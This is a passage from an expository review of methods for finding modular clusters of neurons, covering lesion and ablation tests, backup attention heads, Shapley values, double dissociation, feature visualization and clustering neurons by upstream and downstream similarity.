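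Where researchers have compared ways of removing components from language models, the choice of method has usually changed the size of an effect more than its direction. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component of GPT-2 small ranked as most important for recalling facts under both zeroing and mean ablation, but mean ablation produced smaller effects. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that a model needed for a prediction, and the results of zeroing, mean ablation and resampling agreed to within seven percentage points.

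Zeroing and resampling no longer agreed when the researchers kept those components and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33 per cent of cases with zeroing but in only 3 per cent with resampling. Many of the other components lower the predicted word's score, so zeroing them all can raise that score above its level in the intact model. A good result from keeping a cluster and disabling the rest of the network is therefore suspect if it depends on zeroing.

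### Backups and duplicates

A better replacement value does not help if other neurons take over the missing function. This can happen even though the network does not learn after a lesion, because later neurons receive different inputs and some that were silent may become active.

The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, and it must complete the sentence with "Mary". Three attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) normally copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

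Backups like these are hard to find with single lesions. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component if one only measures each component in the intact model. Their method measures the effect of removing a candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set S, and scores the increase:

$$\text{score}(u)=\text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ intact}$$

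The score ranked a true backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing.

The pair lesions of 2020 use the same idea, and some show large increases in damage. Removing 3-2 lowers the score by 4.3 points in the intact network and by 21.4 points once 4-2 has been removed. This may mean that each partly compensates for the loss of the other, or just that a badly damaged network is fragile. Gong and colleagues separated these explanations in their work on heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that most resembled the real set in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups (the figure fell to 40 per cent), so damage in general was not the cause. No one has reported a similar control for clusters.

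Removing one cluster at a time also fails to reveal a function that another cluster duplicates. Suppose clusters A and B both identify the left digit of a two-digit picture, and accuracy is 90 per cent with either or both of them and 10 per cent with neither. Removing either one alone leaves accuracy at 90 per cent.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives a fairer answer. One starts with every cluster disabled, restores them one at a time in some order, and records how much performance rises when cluster i comes back. Averaging over all n! possible orders gives its value:

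$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)\right]$$

where P is the set of clusters restored before i, and v is performance with only those clusters working. In the example, whichever of A and B returns first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 40. An orchestra is a similar case, according to *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*. The other string players can cover for one who is missing, but the performance suffers badly without the whole section.

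Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried both approaches on a tiny network that played *Space Invaders*. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing one particular neuron had almost no effect, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. The neuron also had the highest Shapley value in the network. It received a harmful connection from another neuron, so removing the whole neuron took away both the useful connection and the harmful one, which probably explains why the score hardly changed. Removing a cluster could hide a function in the same way, because a cluster contains many neurons.

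They also found pairs in which a second lesion restored performance that the first had disrupted, which neuroscientists call the Sprague effect. The last row of the 2020 table resembles this on a small scale. Removing 3-8 normally lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, but raises it by 0.9 points if 1-3 has already been removed.

Combinations are hard to test because there are so many. Sixteen clusters have 65,536 combinations, which is manageable for a small network, but 100 subclusters have about 10³⁰. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to estimate their values from 1,000 random orders. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also considers combinations in its definition of importance. A part is fully unimportant for an input only if removing it completely or partly, alone or together with any other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. Clusters A and B would each seem unimportant when removed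 alone, but they could not both be fully unimportant under this definition.

Hod and colleagues considered duplication mainly as a reason why a cluster might look important. Clustering by activations should group near-copies more readily than clustering by weights, but they point out that it did not produce reliably more important clusters. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or a penalty on large weights. These networks should have less duplication, but their results can't be interpreted as published. The paper prints the same figures for them under lesions as under tests with artificial images, so at least one set must be a copying error.

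### Double dissociation

A lesion that hurts one function more than another is still not enough to assign the lesioned part to that function, because some functions are easier to disrupt. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) disabled the hidden units of a network that repeats words, one at a time. The lesions tended to cause more errors on made-up words than on real ones. If the network had separate units for the two kinds of word, some lesions should have caused more errors on real words, but none did, so made-up words may just be harder.

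Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms one function and spares another, while removing a second part does the reverse. A difference in difficulty between the functions cannot explain both results. The class range used by Hod and colleagues is a weaker test, since it would be large even if removing each cluster mostly harmed the same fragile class. A double dissociation would require two clusters whose removal harms different classes.

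*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports the effects of lesioning units associated with two language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Both lesions did more harm than random ones. In OLMo, an ordinary language model, the scores after the two lesions soon converged as the lesions grew. They stayed apart in OLMoE, which sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks. But the researchers measured the effects of both lesions with the same overall language score, so even this gap is a difference in severity and not a double dissociation.

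A double dissociation can also appear in a network without corresponding modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that learned to read words. Damaging its feed-forward connections mainly impaired reading of abstract words, and damaging its recurrent connections, which feed activity back, mainly impaired reading of concrete words. The network had no separate modules for the two kinds of word, though standard reasoning would infer them from these results. Abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections, and concrete words relied more on the recurrent ones.

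Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which they were the two ends of a bell curve of performance. Searching through clusters makes such accidents likely. The 24 subclusters of the 2020 network form 276 pairs and its ten classes form 45, so there are 12,420 combinations in which a double dissociation could appear. For a convincing test, researchers would have to choose the clusters and functions beforehand, or count how often random groups of neurons give equally strong results.

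Fakhar and Hilgetag add that a double dissociation still consists of two single lesions, so it misses backups and duplicates just as single lesions do. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, accept this criticism but still treat ablation as a central tool. They combine it with two other measures to study networks built from two modules.

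A failure to find a double dissociation also needs careful interpretation, because a network can separate two tasks without using separate neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They assigned neurons to whichever task made their activity vary more, disabled each group, and scored the result with an index of double dissociation that also accounts for damage to the wrong task. The index was 0.59 in networks that used the softplus activation function and 0.00 in networks that used tanh. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08, but removing subspaces, which are directions of activity that each mix many neurons,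 raised it to 0.47. The tanh networks kept the two tasks apart in subspaces rather than in separate neurons, so removing a cluster of neurons could not have revealed the separation.

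## Searching for inputs that excite a whole cluster

Lesions show what a network loses without a cluster, but not what the cluster responds to. To find that out, researchers can search for an input that makes the chosen neurons as active as possible. They usually apply this technique, called feature visualization or activation maximization, to single neurons.

### From one neuron to a group

Training adjusts the weights to suit the images. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It usually starts from random noise. For every pixel, the computer calculates how much a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower the neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the directions that raise the activation, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

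$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation and η is the size of the step. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one. The neuron can therefore reach at least the activation found, and perhaps more with some other image.

Hod and colleagues, whose study first circulated as *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), apply the same search to a subcluster c by maximizing the sum

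$$S(x)=\sum_{i\in c}\left|a_i(x)\right|$$

where a_i is neuron i's value before the nonlinear function. A channel has one such value at each position in the image, so they add up the absolute values over all positions. They took 100 steps for each image and randomly shifted and rescaled the picture along the way. The value of S for the finished image is the activation score.

A simple example shows why a high score suggests that neurons respond to similar things. Suppose that each of 16 neurons computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and that the image and each neuron's list of weights have length 1 (length is the square root of the sum of squares). If all 16 neurons have the same weights, one image can give each of them an activation of 1, for a score of 16. If they respond to 16 unrelated patterns, the best image contains a little of each, so every neuron reaches only ¼ and the score is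 4.

But if the 16 unrelated neurons had weights five times as large, they would score 20 and beat the identical ones. The score also counts a neuron that the image drives to −1 as much as one that it drives to +1. The neuron at −1 passes nothing on to the next layer, so a high-scoring image may silence part of a cluster. Hod and colleagues also use negative values when they cluster by activations, because they expect a strongly negative value to carry information about whether a feature is present.

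Their other measure uses the same image. They feed it through the network, which assigns a probability p_j to each class, and calculate the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads probability across the classes. With ten classes, it is zero if one class gets all the probability and 2.30 if all ten get equal shares. It is 0.50 if one class gets 91 per cent and the others get 1 per cent each. An image that excites a group of cat detectors should be classified as a cat with high probability, which gives low entropy. Entropy may be high for an image that excites a group of edge detectors.

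### Coherent about features but not about classes

Hod and colleagues compared each subcluster with its 19 random control groups on both measures. They used the same networks as in the lesion experiments, except that VGG-19 replaced ResNet-18. Each range in the table covers the results of clustering the whole network and of clustering layer by layer. For the activation score, an effect measure above 1 indicates coherence, while for entropy, a value below 1 does.

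| Network | Clustered by | Activation score: Fisher | Activation score: effect | Entropy: Fisher | Entropy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | weights | 1.21–1.32 | 1.00–1.02 | 0.92–1.23 | 0.93–1.11 |
| MLP, MNIST | activations | 1.34–1.36 | 1.02–1.03 | 1.12–1.15 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | weights | 1.02–1.10 | 1.00 | 0.93–0.99 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | activations | 1.05–1.09 | 0.93 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.97–1.03 |
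| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.00–1.46 | 0.87–1.01 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.12 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 2.34–2.67 | 1.33–1.38 | 1.08–1.12 | 0.93–0.95 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 1.72–1.90 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.06–1.19 | 0.99–1.00 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 1.83–1.85 | 1.06–1.07 | 0.98–1.07 | 1.00 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | weights | 1.91–2.23 | 1.06–1.10 | 1.00–1.03 | 1.00 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | activations | 1.87–2.01 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.98–1.10 | 1.00 |

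For the activation score, 15 of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The highest, 2.67, is about what one would get if every subcluster beat 18 of its 19 controls. Only the CIFAR-10 clusters based on activations have a large effect measure. One image can excite the typical cluster of this kind about twice as strongly as a random group. The advantage is at most about 20 per cent in the ImageNet networks and about 5 per cent in the MLPs. The CIFAR-10 result depends little on the number of clusters. With eight or 12 instead of 16, the Fisher statistics for clustering by activations are still at least 2.6.

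None of the four Fisher statistics for the small CNN is significant. When Hod and colleagues clustered this network by activations, the typical cluster scored about 13 per cent below a random group. This is odd, because this method groups neurons whose activity is related. One possible reason is that squaring the correlations also links two channels if one goes quiet whenever the other is active, and no image can excite both. Another is that some clusters group together channels that are never very active. For the small CNN, only the lesions gave evidence of modular groups, although Hod and colleagues write that both lesions and activation scores did so in each network.

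Entropy hardly distinguishes clusters from random groups. Only four of the 20 Fisher statistics for entropy are significant, three of them in the MLPs, and all four have p-values between 0.013 and the cut-off of 0.025. In the ImageNet networks the entropies for clusters and random groups typically differ by less than 2 per cent.

Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters are coherent with respect to features of the input but not with respect to classes. If so, the neurons in a cluster might all respond to some texture or shape that occurs in many kinds of object. That fits the lesion experiments, in which removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did.

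However, the two tests of class-specificity do not always agree. When the CIFAR-10 networks were clustered as a whole by their weights, the lesions suggested that some clusters are class-specific, but the Fisher statistic for entropy was only 0.99. The network did not clearly assign the images that excited those clusters to any one class. The lesion test is stronger evidence here because it uses real pictures. Entropy depends on how the network classifies an artificial image unlike anything in its training data, so high entropy is only weak evidence that a cluster is not class-specific.

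### Two digits side by side

The clearest positive result comes from the two-digit task, where almost every first-layer cluster favoured one half of the image. Hod and colleagues made each image from a random pair of digits, squeezed to half their width, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. One digit alone gives almost no information about the answer, because every answer is still possible, so the network had to combine information from both halves.

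For this experiment they did not use gradient ascent. They adapted a method by Chihiro Watanabe that works with real test images:

1. For each neuron in the first layer, calculate the correlation between its activation and the brightness of each pixel. Arranged as a picture, these correlations form a map of what the neuron responds to.
2. Compare the maps of the neurons in a cluster, and reverse the signs of any map that mostly disagrees with the others. Go through the cluster 20 times. Without this step, two neurons with opposite responses to the same pixels would cancel out.
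3. Average the maps.

The maps were almost always strong in one half of the image and faint in the other, whether the clusters were based on weights or activations.

This result is easier to interpret than an activation score because we know from the task what the parts should be, so we don't have to guess what a strange picture represents. The digits are also paired at random, so the left one doesn't predict the right one, and a one-sided map must come from neurons that depend on that side. In ordinary photographs, a neuron's activation can be correlated with pixels it doesn't use, because different parts of a scene tend to appear together.

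The result is still only an illustration, because Hod and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not publish a score for how one-sided they were. For clusters based on weights, the result also follows partly from the clustering method. The graph of an MLP includes the input pixels, so first-layer neurons are grouped together partly because they have strong connections to the same pixels. If individual neurons favour one side, clustering will tend to sort them by side. The experiment does show that the neurons favour one side, even though each is connected to every pixel.

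The experiment also stops at the first layer, and the same pattern could not continue through the whole network. Hod and colleagues describe one way a network could add the digits once it has identified them, using 100 neurons, one for each combination of a left and a right digit. Each neuron would receive a weight of 1 from the detectors of its two digits and have a bias of −1. Its sum would be 1 when both digits are present and 0 when only one is, so it would be active only for its own combination and could pass the right answer to the output. Each of these neurons depends on both halves of the image, so the one-sided maps are no evidence about whether clusters in later layers have distinct functions.

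It is also unclear whether a task with two parts makes the wiring of the whole network more clustered. Filan and colleagues compared networks trained on pairs of different images with control networks trained on pairs in which both halves showed the same thing. The networks trained on different images were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

### Near-copies of one detector

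In the example of 16 neurons, the group with the highest possible agreement consisted of identical neurons. A cluster of near-copies would therefore get a very high activation score, even though its neurons only repeat the same detector. Hod and colleagues accept that this kind of coherence would be less interesting than that of a group of neurons carrying out a sub-task with several parts. They give two reasons to think that near-copies are not the whole explanation.

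They argue, as they did for importance, that clustering by activations should collect more near-copies, but that its clusters are not reliably more coherent. This is correct for four of the five kinds of network, and in VGG-19 clustering by weights even has a slight advantage. But in the CIFAR-10 networks the activation-based clusters score far higher, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 against 1.46 and 1.00 for the weight-based clusters, as one would expect if they contained many near-copies. These networks were also trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights, both of which encourage duplication.

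The CIFAR-10 result has another possible explanation besides near-copies. Clustering by activations groups neurons whose activity is related across many images, such as detectors of fur and of whiskers, so it isn't surprising that a single image can excite them all. If so, the high score mostly reflects the relationships that the clustering algorithm already used. The similar scores in the other networks don't rule out near-copies, because two neurons with nearly the same weights have the same neighbours in the weight graph, and clustering by weights will usually put them together too.

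The other argument relies on the CIFAR-10 networks that Hod and colleagues trained without dropout or the penalty. These networks classified 90 to 91 per cent of images correctly, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for the original networks, and according to the paper they often showed more importance and coherence.

The published numbers cannot support this because the copying error mentioned earlier makes the lesion and visualization results for these networks identical. Filan reprints both sets in his thesis.

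The duplicated numbers probably come from the visualization tests, which would mean that the lesion results for these networks are missing. In the original CIFAR-10 networks, the standard errors of the effect measures are 0.030 to 0.066 for accuracy loss but only 0.004 to 0.011 for the activation score. The standard errors in the duplicated rows are 0.003 to 0.007, close to those for the activation score. The figures for class range and entropy support the same conclusion.

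If so, the comparison favours the objection:

| CIFAR-10 clustering | Fisher, with dropout and penalty | Fisher, without | Effect, with | Effect, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.46 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Activations, whole network | 2.34 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Activations, layer by layer | 2.67 | 1.76 | 1.38 | 1.05 |

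All four Fisher statistics for the activation score are lower in the networks that should have fewer near-copies. For the clusters based on activations, the typical advantage over random groups falls from about 100 per cent to between 7 and 10 per cent. Near-copies could therefore explain most of the largest effect in the visualization tests, but perhaps not all of it, since two of the Fisher statistics are still well above the chance value of 0.98. This reasoning depends on a guess about which rows someone copied, and checking that guess would require the original data.

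### How far the artificial images can be trusted

People often struggle to make sense of feature visualizations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) observe that current methods often produce unrecognizable images full of repeated patterns, and they propose a method based on matching distributions to make the images easier to understand. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reviews experiments in which people had to work out what a neuron responds to. In one, photographs helped more than artificial images, and in another the artificial images helped, but not significantly more than photographs did.

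The activation score avoids this problem because nobody needs to understand the picture. The score depends on whether neurons that respond together to an artificial image also respond together to real ones.

A search for high activations can move very far from real images. For example, Filan and his collaborators trained a network to predict rewards in *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character tries to reach a coin. They then adjusted a scene from the game to raise the predicted reward. The prediction reached 50 after 8 steps, 229 after 64 and 1,401 after 128, by which time random-looking pixels filled almost the whole picture. The 100-step searches of Hod and colleagues did not penalize unnatural images, so little besides the random shifts, rotations and rescalings kept them from also moving far from real images.

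Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether an ordinary image classifier processes feature visualizations in the same way as photographs. They made visualizations that strongly excited the output neuron for a class, such as cats, and measured how similar the activations these caused in each layer were to those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

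That experiment used visualizations of single output neurons, but most clusters are in hidden layers, so it does not directly show that the activation scores are misleading. There is more reason to doubt the entropy scores, which depend on how all the later layers process the artificial image.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the visualizations were unrelated to the neurons' normal behaviour. In one, they added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.49 per cent accuracy. With this circuit, a neuron could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. Altering every neuron in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they added filters that did not respond to ordinary images. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations,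 but they worked as before on real images and the network's accuracy did not change. Altering only some of a layer's units this way could produce a group with a very high activation score but no shared function.

No one tampered with the networks that Hod and colleagues studied. But Geirhos and colleagues prove that there is a more general limit to what the highest point of a function can reveal. Suppose one knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and wants to predict its response to a new image. Guessing the halfway value every time guarantees an error of no more than half the range:

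$$\left|f(x)-\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\right|\le\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

If we know only that f is part of a neural network, no other prediction method gives a better guarantee. For any such method, there is a network with the same extreme images and activations for which the error is at least this large. The same limit applies to the summed activation of a cluster, because a network can compute that too. But this is a worst-case result, and the neurons that training produces may be much more predictable.

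Many neurons also respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes this search harder to interpret. *Local vs distributed representations* reports three experiments in which 560 participants chose which of two pictures belonged with a set of nine. They did better when the nine pictures all excited a particular combination of neurons than when they all excited a single neuron, especially in the deepest layers. If each neuron in a cluster responds to four patterns and the neurons share only one, gradient ascent may find an image containing the shared pattern. The cluster would then get a high score, even though its neurons could be responding to different patterns in most real images.

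Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining feature visualization with other evidence, such as real images, and using it to explore a network but not to confirm what its parts do. A high activation score is therefore a reason to examine a cluster more closely. Showing that its neurons work together on ordinary inputs requires measuring their responses to those inputs.

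## Grouping neurons by what drives them and by what they drive

Researchers formed most of the clusters in the earlier tests from a network's weights, then looked for the clusters' functions. In 2022 Lange, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording instead measured how similar neurons were in function on ordinary test images and clustered them by those similarities, without building a weight graph.

Two neurons can be similar in function in two ways. They have high upstream similarity if inputs affect them in similar ways, and high downstream similarity if they have similar effects on the output or on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden neurons shows that the two can differ completely:

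| Neuron | Reads | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| a | input 1 | output 1 |
| b | input 1 | output 2 |
| c | input 2 | output 1 |
| d | input 2 | output 2 |

By upstream similarity, a belongs with b, and c with d. By downstream similarity, a belongs with c, and b with d.

### Four measures of similarity

Lange and colleagues used two upstream measures. One is the size of the covariance between two neurons' activations, h_i and h_j, across K images:

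$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\right)\right|$$

This is high if the same images make both neurons more active than usual. Because of the absolute value, it is just as high if one neuron becomes more active whenever the other becomes less active.

Input sensitivity compares how the neurons react to small changes in each image:

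$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Here x_p is the brightness of pixel p, and each derivative is the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel gets brighter. The measure is high if the same pixels matter for both neurons' activations.

The downstream measures look at what happens after the neurons. Output sensitivity compares their effects on y_m, the score that the network gives to class m:

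$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The other downstream measure uses second derivatives of the loss L, which make up what mathematicians call a Hessian matrix:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

It measures how much the effect of changing one neuron depends on the other's activation. The idea comes from the engineer Hod Lipson, who argued in 2007 that the more the effect of part of a system depends on elements outside that part, the less modular the part is.

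In the four-neuron network, suppose all weights are 1, the inputs are positive and vary independently with variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Both upstream measures are then 1 for the pair a and b and 0 for the pair a and c. Both downstream measures are 0 for a and b and 1 for a and c.

Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides S_ij by the square root of the product of S_ii and S_jj. This turns covariance into the absolute value of the ordinary correlation coefficient and prevents a few highly variable neurons from dominating the result. Lange and colleagues weren't sure whether the raw sizes matter, so they used both versions of all four measures.

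### From similarities to clusters

The similarities between neurons in a layer form a graph that, unlike a weight graph, links neurons within the same layer directly. Lange and colleagues looked for the division of each layer into clusters that gave the highest Q, which here is the share of similarity inside clusters minus the share expected by chance.

For the upstream similarities of the four neurons, dividing the neurons into {a, b} and {c, d} puts all the similarity inside clusters. Chance would put half of it there, so Q is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing them into {a, c} and {b, d} puts none of the similarity inside clusters, so Q is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. For the downstream similarities, Q is −0.5 for the first division and 0.5 for the second.

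For larger layers, the search is approximate. It first splits the layer in two and keeps splitting the parts as long as this raises Q. It then picks neurons at random and tries moving them to other clusters, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q because this can lead to a better division later. For layers of 64 neurons, it rarely found more than six clusters, and training hardly changed the number.

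To compare two divisions of the same layer, Lange and colleagues used a score called Element Similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. When all clusters are the same size, the score is the fraction of a neuron's cluster in one division that is also in its cluster in the other, averaged over all neurons. Even unrelated divisions score above zero, because a neuron's two clusters both contain that neuron. For example, two unrelated divisions of 64 neurons into four clusters of 16 would score about 0.29 on average. Other ways of comparing the divisions gave similar results.

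This method considers only pairs of neurons, so it can miss relationships that involve three or more. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, independently of each other, and a third is active only when exactly one of them is. No two of the three are correlated, although any two determine the third. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also doubt that the chance level used in Q, which is based on random connections in a network, is the right baseline for similarity of function.

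### Four failed predictions

Lange and colleagues trained 270 MLPs, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, to recognise MNIST digits. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Nine settings varied an L2 penalty, which is based on the squares of the weights, and seven varied an L1 penalty, which is based on their absolute sizes. The other 14 varied the dropout rate from 5 to 70 per cent. They discarded 21 networks that classified fewer than 80 per cent of test images correctly, all of which had extreme regularization, leaving 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks for comparison.

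They made four predictions beforehand, and all of them failed to some degree:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q, because it spreads functions over many neurons | Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did |
| The L2 penalty has little effect on Q | Q rose |
| The L1 penalty raises Q by removing connections between groups | The effect was surprisingly weak and similar to that of L2 |
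| All the similarity measures give broadly the same picture | Upstream and downstream measures gave different clusters |

The last failure matters most for whether clusters have distinct functions. On average, the upstream measures gave similar groupings of neurons to one another, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little overlap between the upstream and downstream groupings. Every comparison used the same layer of the same network, so this difference can only come from how similarity was defined. Normalization had little effect on average.

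These averages combine results that varied with regularization. With weak regularization, even the upstream measures hardly agreed with one another, and they agreed strongly only as regularization increased. So in a lightly regularized network, grouping neurons by what drives them may not give a single set of clusters either. The clearest exception to the split between upstream and downstream measures came with a strong L1 penalty, where the two kinds of clusters agreed moderately, but only when the downstream measures were not normalized.

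In the untrained networks, incoming and outgoing weights are independent random numbers, so neurons that respond to similar inputs would not be expected to affect similar outputs. Training made these two kinds of similarity match only slightly more closely. The agreement among the upstream measures came from training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks.

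The mathematics suggests why. Assume that the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, and write g_mi for the effect of neuron i on the score of class m. In a network of this kind, the second derivative of the loss for one image is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}=\sum_m p_m\left(g_{mi}-\bar g_i\right)\left(g_{mj}-\bar g_j\right)$$

where p_m is the probability that the network gives to class m and ḡ_i is the average of neuron i's effects, weighted by those probabilities. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. The Hessian measure is then close to one-tenth of output sensitivity, calculated after subtracting each neuron's average effect on the ten classes. The two downstream measures are therefore closely related by construction, and their agreement is weak evidence that they have found real modules.

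The upstream measures have no such identity linking them. Covariance depends on which pixels tend to be bright together in real digits, while input sensitivity treats every pixel separately. So the agreement between them after training is better evidence that the networks learned groups of neurons with similar responses.

Lange and colleagues recognise that MNIST is a limited test of modularity, because identifying a digit may not divide into meaningful sub-tasks. In the June 2022 journal version of their study, they describe their networks more broadly, as feedforward networks trained on classification tasks, and report the same split between the two families.

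### Dropout and near-copies

Dropout raised Q without changing the number of clusters much. Lange and colleagues conclude that the neurons within each cluster had become near-copies of one another. This makes sense because copies make a feature more robust to dropout. If training switches off half the neurons at random, a feature with one detector is unavailable half the time, but a feature with four identical detectors is unavailable only one time in 16.

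Near-copies raise Q even when they don't make the clusters any more different from each other. For example, if two large clusters of equal size have a similarity of 0.4 between neurons in the same cluster and 0.2 between neurons in different ones, about two-thirds of the similarity is inside the clusters, so Q is about 0.17. If the similarity inside clusters rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, Q rises to about 0.32.

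Lange and colleagues inferred the copying from the similarity scores and did not test it, for example by removing supposed copies one at a time. The copies may also be incomplete, because dropout's effect was clearest in the upstream measures. This suggests that neurons came to respond to the same inputs but not necessarily to have the same effects on the output. If they had become alike in both ways, the upstream and downstream clusters should also have become more similar.

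Near-copies could also explain some of the clustering in weight graphs, because they have similar connections. In the pruned MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues, dropout tripled the gap in average n-cut between the networks and their shuffled versions, from 0.30 to 0.90. Of their CIFAR-10 networks, only those trained with dropout and then pruned were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled versions. With dropout as the only regularizer, the average n-cut was 6.34, against 7.98 after shuffling. Without any regularization, it was 8.13, against 3.60 after shuffling. But near-copies produced by dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because the MNIST networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions even without dropout.

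### What clusters based on weights can match

The clustering algorithms used in these studies put each neuron in one cluster. If grouping neurons by what drives them gives different clusters from grouping them by what they drive, a clustering based on weights cannot match both. It may match one or mix the two.

The weights contain information about both what drives a neuron and what it drives, most directly at the two ends of the network. In the first hidden layer, the input sensitivity of two neurons is the overlap between their incoming weights (the absolute value of the dot product) multiplied by the share of images that activate both neurons. In the last hidden layer, output sensitivity is the overlap between their outgoing weights and does not depend on the images. A weight graph loses part of this information because it ignores signs. Two neurons with incoming weights of (1, 1) and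 (1, −1) look identical in the graph, but their overlap is zero.

The graph also adds incoming and outgoing weights together, so their relative sizes matter. The graph of the four-neuron network is a ring of eight nodes: input 1, a, output 1, c, input 2, d, output 2, b, and back to input 1. Splitting a ring into two connected pieces means cutting two edges. Cutting one outgoing edge from the a–b side and one from the c–d side, on opposite sides of the ring, keeps a with b and c with d. Cutting two opposite incoming edges instead keeps a with c and b with d. If all incoming weights have size u and all outgoing weights have size v, the n-cuts are

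$$\text{grouping by input: }\frac{v}{u+v}\qquad\text{grouping by output: }\frac{u}{u+v}$$

The smaller of these is the lowest n-cut of any two-way split.

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | N-cut, grouped by input | N-cut, grouped by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The best cut groups the neurons by input when the incoming weights are larger and by output when the outgoing weights are larger.

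The choice of grouping affects how the clusters perform in tests. One input can strongly excite both a and b, so they would do well in a search for inputs that excite the whole cluster. But removing them takes input 1's contribution away from both outputs equally. Removing a and c silences output 1 and leaves output 2 intact, and such selective damage suggests a specialized function.

This may help to explain the results of Hod and colleagues, whose clusters often shared input features but usually did not affect particular classes. Their activation-based clusters group neurons whose activations correlate across images, which is an upstream measure. In the CIFAR-10 networks, these clusters had the highest activation scores but were typically no more important than random groups. Clustering by weights may also group neurons more by upstream similarity in parts of the MLPs. A neuron in the first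 hidden layer has 784 incoming connections and 256 outgoing ones, and one in the last hidden layer has 256 incoming and ten outgoing, so the incoming weights probably count for more in the graph.

No one has directly tested that explanation. Hod and colleagues clustered the same networks by weights and by activations, but they compared how the clusters performed, not which neurons each cluster contained. They also did not cluster neurons by downstream similarity.

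### Changing the clusters without changing the function

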